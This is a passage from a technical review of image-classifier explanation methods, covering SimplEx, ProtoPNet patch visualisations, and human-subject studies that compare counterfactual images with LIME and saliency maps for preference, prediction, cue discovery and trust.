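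$$A\sum_c w^c h^c + b = \sum_c w^c \left(A h^c + b\right),$$

because the weights sum to one. Let the score in the example be $1 + 4h_1 - 2h_2$. The three corpus images then score 1, 5 and −1, and their weighted average is $0.5 + 1 - 0.3 = 1.2$, the same as the score at (0.2, 0.3). For the image at (0.8, 0.8), the average is 2.0 and the true score is 2.6. Crabbé and colleagues prove that this error can never exceed the residual times the largest factor by which the last layer stretches a vector. Here the factor is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, and the limit is 1.9.

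This holds for the raw scores but not for the probabilities that the network computes from them. In a problem with two labels, suppose one corpus image has a raw score of 4 (a probability of 0.98) and another has a raw score of −2 (a probability of 0.12). If SimplEx weights them equally, it predicts a raw score of 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.55.

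The weights may not be unique either. Adding a fourth corpus image at (1, 1) makes a second exact solution possible for (0.2, 0.3), with weights of 0.7, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In this solution the image at (1, 0) has zero weight, although the network, its score and the image to be explained are the same. Crabbé and colleagues show that the solution is always unique if no corpus image is redundant in this way. That condition limits the corpus to 51 images when the representation has 50 numbers, as in their digit network, but they used 1,000.

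### From examples back to pixels

SimplEx also marks the pixels in each corpus image that account for the match. It starts from a baseline $x^0$ with representation $h^0$, which is an all-black image for digits, and follows a straight line from there to corpus image $x^c$. The integrated Jacobian of pixel $i$ is the shift in the representation that this pixel causes along the way:

$$j_i^c = (x_i^c - x_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\left(x^0 + t\,(x^c - x^0)\right) dt.$$

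The formula is that of integrated gradients with the representation in place of the score. SimplEx then measures how far each shift points from the baseline toward the explained image:

$$p_i^c = \frac{\langle h - h^0,\; j_i^c \rangle}{\|h - h^0\|^2}.$$

A pixel with a positive value moves the representation toward that of the explained image, and one with a negative value moves it away. If the corpus matches the image exactly, the products $w^c p_i^c$ sum to 1 over all pixels and corpus images.

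An image's weight can differ greatly from the total contribution of its pixels. In the example with three corpus images, let the black baseline lie at (0, 0), the same point as the first corpus image. That image has the largest weight, 0.5, but its pixel contributions add up to zero. The second and third images have weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and their pixel contributions add up to 0.31 and 0.69. A user who reads the weights and one who reads the coloured pixels would disagree about which image matters most.

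A pixel that is black in the corpus image always gets a score of zero, because it equals the baseline. SimplEx therefore cannot show that the gap at the top of a four matters, and neither can LIME with black replacement.

### How well the averages fit

Crabbé and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, drew 1,000 training digits as the corpus and used them to rebuild the representations of test digits, repeating the experiment ten times. $R^2$ was close to 1 for both the representations and the scores, and it stopped rising once the reconstruction could use five corpus images. Plain averages of the nearest neighbours fitted best with few neighbours and got worse as less relevant images were added.

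SimplEx's lead in the representation is unsurprising. Its search includes every average of neighbours, so it cannot do worse if the search works. The fit to the scores is more informative. Crabbé and colleagues also compared SimplEx with the representer theorem, a formula that writes a network's score as a sum over all its training images. On MNIST the theorem's $R^2$ was −7.2, far worse than always predicting the mean, but they applied it to only the corpus, which violates its assumptions. To suit the theorem, they also trained the network with a strong penalty on large weights, which lowered its accuracy from above 99% to about 95%. The fit might be different for a network trained in the usual way.

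"Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples" tested SimplEx's pixel attributions by blacking out the most important pixels in each of 500 corpus digits and measuring how much the residual error grew when the corpus was used to approximate the representations of 100 test digits. When few pixels were blacked out, the error grew more with the pixels SimplEx chose than with those integrated gradients chose. When many were blacked out, the two methods were equivalent. The test favours SimplEx because it measures changes in the representation, while integrated gradients rank pixels by their effect on the score.

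The residual can help detect images that the corpus does not cover. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 digits with 100 handwritten letters, which the network had never seen, and sorted them by residual. The letters tended to come first, but nearest-neighbour averages detected them about as well. In a test on prostate cancer records with an American corpus, SimplEx was better than nearest-neighbour averages at picking out British patients from a mix of British and American ones.

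None of these experiments measures whether similar images get similar explanations. The published procedure starts from equal weights and has no random step, so two runs with the same corpus should agree, but a different random corpus contains different images. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, studied networks whose output stays exactly the same when the image is shifted. Explanations based on an internal representation are guaranteed to stay the same only if that representation also stays the same. At earlier layers, the representation shifts with the image, so the chosen examples can change even though the classification does not.

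### Between two examples

SimplEx can give corpus images any weight between 0 and 1, but the only images the user sees are those from the corpus. If it explains a digit as an equal mix of a particular nine and a particular four, it cannot show what lies halfway between them. The classifier has no decoder to turn the midpoint of their representations back into an image, and overlaying the two digits pixel by pixel would give a double exposure with a quite different representation. Interpolating in an autoencoder's latent space can show the nine's loop opening and the step at which the label changes, but the user cannot learn either from two corpus images and their weights.

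The user also has to guess which shared property produced the match. If SimplEx relates a wolf to three other wolves in snow, the reason could be the snow, the fur or the pose. The coloured pixels help the user tell whether the snow or the animal mattered, but not whether the fur's colour or its texture did. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot see why it counts as similar. When Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians a SimplEx explanation of a cancer prediction, nine agreed that it matters which features make two patients alike.

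A well-chosen corpus can help narrow down which property a classifier responds to. For example, a user could give SimplEx a corpus containing only huskies in snow and wolves on grass. If the classifier responds to snow alone, SimplEx will assign nearly all the weight to the huskies when it explains an image of a wolf in snow. This works only for properties that the user thinks of and can find in separate photographs, but it needs no generator or masking.

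### Networks built to compare

Prototype networks make the comparison with examples part of the classification itself. The best known is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018). *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes how it works:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature lists, for example 7 by 7.
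2. ProtoPNet compares each of its prototypes with every position on the grid and keeps the highest similarity. Each prototype belongs to one class and is a feature list from a patch of a training image.
3. The score of a class is the sum of the similarities to its own prototypes, minus half the similarities to those of other classes.

With one prototype per class, a bird with a similarity of 3 to a sparrow's wing and 1 to a finch's beak scores $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ for "sparrow" and $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ for "finch". ProtoPNet computes its scores with these sums, so they account for each score exactly. But ProtoPNet has to be trained as a classifier itself. Like the grouped model of You and colleagues, it cannot be used to explain why an existing network labelled an image as it did.

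The similarities in the sums are between lists of numbers, but the user sees two patches of pixels. To draw a patch, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and takes the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. In a 224 by 224 image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 by 50 square. Because this share is fixed, the rectangle can be compact whether the prototype responds to an eye or to the whole bird. Each position on the grid also depends on a much larger area of the image than the square beneath it.

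### Do the patches show what drives the score?

Several studies have used other methods to trace the similarity back to the pixels, and their maps often disagree with the rectangular patches. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) applied two gradient-type methods to photographs of birds and cars. It found the patches imprecise for both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The patches often made the networks seem to rely on the background, but this was mostly an error in the visualisation and largely disappeared with the more faithful maps.

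*Keep the Faith* (2023) compared ProtoPNet's own maps with maps based on Shapley values. On medical images of the torso, ProtoPNet's maps highlighted much of the background, while the Shapley maps stayed within the body. The opposite error appeared on photographs of dogs, where ProtoPNet's maps suggested small parts and the Shapley maps spread over the whole picture, with the dogs' outlines clearly visible. The two kinds of map cannot both be right, although Shapley values are an imperfect standard because they depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

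One approach keeps the network but changes how its prototypes are visualised. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) does this by cutting out the 2% of pixels that a gradient-type method ranks highest. To compare such methods, it blacks out the top-ranked pixels and records how the similarity to the prototype changes. This is the deletion test with similarity in place of the class score, and black patches may distort it in the same way. Another approach changes the network. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses a segmentation model to tie each prototype to one view of the input, and reports that ProtoPNet's response is spread over the image rather than focused on a clear attribute. It acknowledges that poor segmentation masks cause difficulties.

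*ProteinPNet* (2025) tests a prototype network for images of proteins in tissue on artificial images with a planted pattern, so the area its maps should highlight is known. The network classified the test images with 100% accuracy, and in every run its maps recovered the exact area of the pattern for at least one of the classes. In one run, the network used empty space as a prototype to represent the absence of the key pattern. This is a valid way to distinguish two classes, but a user would struggle to interpret a patch of white. The result shows that the maps can be accurate when the cue is compact and nothing else separates the classes. Images of birds and dogs are harder because their cues may extend over the whole animal.

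Even a correctly placed patch doesn't show which of its properties matters. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) addresses prototypes in PIP-Net, a related network, when their best-matching patches fall into two or more concepts. Its method copies such a prototype, sorts the patches into separate sets and retrains only the prototype concerned, so that each copy represents one concept. The resulting examples are clearer, but they come from a slightly altered network.

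## Do people understand a classifier better from changed images than from marked regions?

People can misread even a faithful explanation, and only experiments with people can show how often they do. Such experiments measure four outcomes. Preference is which explanation people choose or rate more highly. Prediction is whether they can say which label the classifier will give an image. Discovery is whether they can name a property the classifier uses, especially one it should ignore. Trust is how confident they are in the classifier.

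People can like an explanation and trust the classifier more without being able to predict its labels. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, and the explanation consists of photographs of other wolves. Someone who likes this explanation may still fail to predict that the classifier will label a husky in snow "wolf".

### What people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 online workers on Mechanical Turk to compare explanations. Each image question showed a CIFAR-10 photograph, the network's label and two explanations, and participants picked the better explanation. The options included LIME, SHAP, two kinds of heatmap, and the training images most similar to the photograph according to the network's last convolutional layer. Participants chose the training images in 89.6% of the questions that offered them. For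 short texts, they preferred LIME's highlighted words.

Participants in this study did not have to use the explanations to complete a task. A row of ship photographs next to a ship labelled "ship" looks convincing whatever the network responded to, so people might have liked randomly chosen ships just as much. The examples were also real photographs, so the result does not show how people would rate altered images.

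*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) does compare changed images with marked regions, but it too relies on participants' opinions. They rated the usefulness of altered images, LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps, and whether a second explanation added anything to the first.

Some recent studies have the same limit. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification, but they did not have to predict a label. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps on photographs with at least two objects and named the class that the model was focusing on. This tests whether a heatmap is legible, but someone can name the highlighted object without knowing which of its properties matters to the classifier or how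 the classifier would label another photograph.

### Predicting the classifier's label

The advantage of changed images over LIME was clearest in a study of chest X-rays. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect pneumonia with 91.7% accuracy, and two generators, one to make healthy lungs look diseased and one to do the reverse. They randomly divided 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care, into three groups. One group saw these counterfactual images, one saw LIME's five most important SLIC superpixels, and one saw heatmaps from LRP. Participants predicted the network's label for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified, and learned the answer after each one.

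The counterfactual group predicted the labels better than the LIME group by 1.55 standard deviations and better than the LRP group by 1.47. It was also more satisfied with its explanations than either group, by 0.64 and 0.70 standard deviations respectively.

However, participants could look at the explanation while predicting, and a counterfactual can reveal the answer. If the counterfactual shows cloudier lungs than the original, the network must have labelled the original healthy. The generators changed the label for 94.7% of the test images, so someone who followed this rule would usually be right, even if they could not predict the label of an X-ray shown without a counterfactual. LIME's regions do not reveal the label this way, because cloudy and clear areas occur in similar parts of the lungs.

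Participants also described in their own words what the network relied on. The counterfactual group mentioned cloudiness or clarity more often, scoring 0.66 standard deviations above the LIME group. People in the LIME and LRP groups often named places, such as the abdomen or the spine. This fits the limits of a region weight, which shows where an effect is but not which property causes it.

Mertes and colleagues counted cloudiness as the correct answer because the dataset's disease label stands for cloudy lungs, not because they had planted it as a cue. Generators also learn differences between classes that the classifier ignores, so the changed images might have emphasised cloudiness even if the classifier relied partly on something else.

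Unlike the X-ray study, *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), a later study from the same research group, included a group that saw no explanations. In the study, 131 people aged 18 to 29 predicted whether a network would label each of eight Fashion-MNIST pictures "ankle boot" or "sneaker". The network had misclassified four of the pictures. Participants saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. Alterfactuals change the shoe as much as possible while keeping its label.

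Alterfactuals improved prediction by 0.79 standard deviations over no explanation, and both kinds together improved it by 0.97. The paper reports no significant gain for counterfactuals alone. Their effect follows roughly from the other comparisons: alterfactuals beat no explanation by 0.79 and counterfactuals by 0.51, so counterfactuals beat no explanation by about

$$0.79 - 0.51 = 0.28.$$

A study with 33 people per group would detect an effect of this size only about one time in five. A small benefit is therefore possible, but the result does not confirm the large advantage found with X-rays.

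The alterfactuals may have done better because they show the label more directly. If an alterfactual looks like a boot, the network probably labelled the original "boot". With a counterfactual, the user has to remember that the original got the opposite label.

The explanations did not significantly change which features people considered relevant, such as the presence of a boot shaft or the colour of the shoe. The control group already did well on this question, probably because most people know how boots and sneakers differ.

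In a stricter test, people see explanations for some images and then predict the network's labels for others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments of this kind with 1,150 people in total. One experiment used a network trained on biased photographs of huskies and wolves. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and then predicted its labels for seven new ones. While studying the five images, one group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw a saliency map that contained no information about the network.

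The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the labels than no explanation did. A study without a control group can therefore fail to show that an explanation does harm. If counterfactuals beat LIME in such a study, the counterfactuals may have helped, LIME may have misled people, or both.

Few studies compare both kinds of explanation with no explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes one with 26 participants. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual explanations, which marked the regions responsible for the difference between two labels, 74.3% with ordinary marked regions and 71.1% without an explanation. The differences were significant only at confidence levels of 87% and 51%, below the usual 95%. The counterfactual explanations also only marked regions, so the study provides little evidence about images that a generator has redrawn.

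### Finding a planted cue

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people can name the properties a classifier uses. They drew two kinds of animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs is moved inward or outward. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so learning colour could help the classifier tell them apart. The shape of the blocks was also linked to the class, while background colour and posture were not.

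The classifier was an invertible neural network, so it could generate its own counterfactuals. It turns an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score $w^\top z + b$. Sixt and colleagues moved the features along $w$ and turned them back into an image:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta f = \alpha\,w^\top w.$$

Each step changes the score by a known amount, so a series of such images shows how an animal changes as its score rises.

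Sixt and colleagues kept 192 of 240 participants after excluding unusable responses. One group saw rows of these transformations, another saw 50 ordinary images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score, and a third saw "concepts", sets of images whose highlighted regions activate similar internal features. Everyone then judged whether five properties were relevant to the classifier. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

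| Correct answers, in percent | Transformations | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Average | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Transformations and sorted images did not differ significantly overall, but transformations made people better at recognising leg position and colour. Colour is the stronger evidence because it was a planted cue that was hard to find. Only 49% of participants identified it in an earlier test with sorted images alone. Many people dismissed colour because they expected a relevant property to separate the classes perfectly, and they saw both blue and red animals of each kind.

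But the transformations also made people worse at judging the background. A separate network measured how much each property changed along a series. On average, leg position changed by 0.662, colour by 0.440 and the background by only 0.045. Still, 21 participants noticed the background changing, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that it was relevant, accounting for all but one of this group's 13 wrong answers about the background.

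Those participants were partly right. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's labels, compared with 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. Unlike the background, block shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction. A yes-or-no question about relevance doesn't capture this difference.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that a counterfactual differ noticeably from the original and ideally change only one concept. The results for colour and background support both recommendations, but the counterfactuals produced with this classifier's own inverse changed more than one concept.

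The concepts group did much worse than chance, which suggests that the highlighted regions misled people. Several participants expected only the legs to be highlighted if their position mattered, but the highlighting covered the whole animal. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting cannot separate them. These results do not transfer directly to LIME, because the chosen concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (between 0.21 and 0.34) and Sixt and colleagues did not test a heatmap. They note that earlier studies of bias discovery mostly tested saliency maps on a single, simple cue, such as a background or a watermark. Marked regions are more likely to reveal such a cue because it occupies a separate region.

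It is also unclear whether changing the images gradually helped. Sixt and colleagues did not compare a full series with only its first and last images. In the X-ray study, a slider gradually blended the original with the counterfactual, but the LIME and LRP groups had a slider too, so the slider does not explain the difference between the groups. The evidence therefore supports showing a changed image, but does not establish that adding the steps in between helps.

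Newer studies with planted or artificial cues measure other things. For *DEXTER* (2025), 100 people rated how well text reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias in classifiers trained with and without it. The true cue was known, but participants judged the reports instead of looking for the bias themselves.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) tests whether human judgement can help repair a classifier. A person sees an image with its counterfactual and decides whether to add the counterfactual to the training data. Because extra training images might help by themselves, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects counterfactuals at random serves as a control. Most of the experiments replace the person with a network trained on data without the artificial cue. Like those with the simulated user of Bender and colleagues,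 these experiments can measure how useful the images are to someone who judges them well, but they don't test people's judgement.

### Trust in a wrong label

The strongest evidence that trust can rise when it should not comes from a survey on ABELE, a method that explains a label with images decoded from a latent space. Metta and colleagues asked 156 people about ten skin lesions. Most had a scientific background, and about 40 had studied medicine or dermatology. For each lesion, participants rated their confidence in the classifier's label from 0 to 100, saw ABELE's explanation and rated it again. The label was correct for every lesion except the sixth, for which Metta and colleagues deliberately used a wrong label and matching examples.

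| Confidence in the label | Specialists, before | Specialists, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct labels, average | 73.2 | 80.7 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| One wrong label | 39.2 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 76.3 |

Confidence rose by about 8 points for the correct labels and by 22 for the wrong one. Specialists were more sceptical of the wrong label at first, but the explanation raised their confidence just as much. Confidence in the wrong label had more room to rise because it started low, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the specialists' confidence for another lesion started at 59.2 and fell to 57.2.

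A single misclassified lesion cannot show how often this happens. The study also had no group that rated the labels twice without an explanation, so part of the rise may come from looking at the same image again. But the problem follows from ABELE's design, because its exemplars share the original's label and so will seem to support that label even when it is wrong.

Participants also classified lesions themselves, choosing between two diagnoses with the help of two exemplars and two counter-exemplars. They were right 82.0% of the time, and the specialists were right 91.3% of the time. Metta and colleagues take this as support for the explanations, but without a control group it is unclear how well participants would have done from the lesion alone. The task also measured how well participants could diagnose lesions, not how well they could predict the classifier's label, although the correct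 diagnosis and the classifier's label matched for most images.

Both groups found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. This result is some evidence against the idea that people learn from seeing what would change the label, but it may depend on the number of classes. With eight possible diagnoses, a counter-exemplar shows only one of the seven alternatives.

The specialists' confidence averaged 78.0 on the first five lesions and 64.0 on the last four. Metta and colleagues conclude that wrong advice lowered the specialists' trust in the classifier. But the later questions used different lesions, so harder images could have caused the same drop.

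A 2024 article by Metta and colleagues reports the same survey with the same figures, so it is not independent confirmation. It also claims that specialists benefited from detailed technical explanations and laypeople from simpler visual ones, but the survey does not support this because everyone saw the same kind of explanation.

In the X-ray study, Mertes and colleagues point out that people trusted the network about as much with LIME as with counterfactuals, although they predicted its labels much less well with LIME. This would be another case of unjustified trust, but the paper's statistics for the difference in trust, a $t$ value of −0.29 and a $p$ value of 0.07, are inconsistent. Another comparison in the paper has a $t$ value of −2.12 and a $p$ value just under 0.06, so the −0.29 is probably a misprint, and trust was probably somewhat lower with LIME.

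Other results from that study suggest that changed images do more than seem convincing. The counterfactual group was more confident in its predictions than the other groups, but only when those predictions were correct. In the shoe study, satisfaction was nearly the same for all three kinds of explanation, between 3.54 and 3.65 on a five-point scale, even though people predicted the labels better with alterfactuals than with counterfactuals.

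Finding a wrong cue does not always reduce trust. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This is one reason the researchers instead asked participants whether individual properties were relevant.

### How far the results reach

The table compares the main studies by what they measured and what they used as a standard.

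| Study | People | Outcome | Group without explanation | Cue planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeyakumar and colleagues | 455 | Preference | No | No |
| *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* | 65 | Opinion and trust | No | No |
| Metta and colleagues | 156 | Trust, diagnosis | No, but ratings before and after | No |
| Mertes and colleagues | 118 | Prediction, description, trust | No | No |
| *Relevant Irrelevance* | 131 | Prediction, relevant features, satisfaction | Yes | No |
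| Sixt and colleagues | 192 | Discovery | No, but images sorted by score | Yes |
| *Sparks of Explainability* | 1,150 in all | Prediction | Yes | Biased data in one experiment |

None of the studies in the table combines altered images, LIME, a group without explanations and a planted cue. The X-ray study compares altered images with LIME but has no planted cue or group without explanations, and the study with block animals has a planted cue but no LIME group. A new study could fill this gap by training people on images with explanations and then asking them to predict the labels of new images that contain the cue without the object, such as a snowy field with a husky.

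The tasks are also narrow. X-rays, shoes and block animals each had only two labels, and pneumonia may suit changed images unusually well. Mertes and colleagues suggest that their method helps most when the classifier responds to texture and the important regions are the same for both labels. If the cue is a small object with a fixed place, marking its region might be enough. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explores a possible combination for a bird classifier, in which users select an attribute, see the edited bird and read the new prediction. However, it used mock-ups, so it could study how people respond to the interface but not test what they learn about a real classifier.

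The explanations also differed in quality. Mertes and colleagues trained their generators specifically for the X-ray network but ran LIME mostly with default settings and hid its negative weights, which had confused people in a pilot study. The shoe study showed only counterfactuals that changed the label, although the generator failed for 12.3% of images. A user asking about a particular image would also encounter those failures.

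Few participants were specialists, and specialists may need different images. The X-ray generators exaggerate the signs of disease until the network assigns the new label with high confidence, which makes the change easy for laypeople to see. Mertes and colleagues expect that specialists might find this overdone and prefer images closer to the point where the label changes, but did not test such images.
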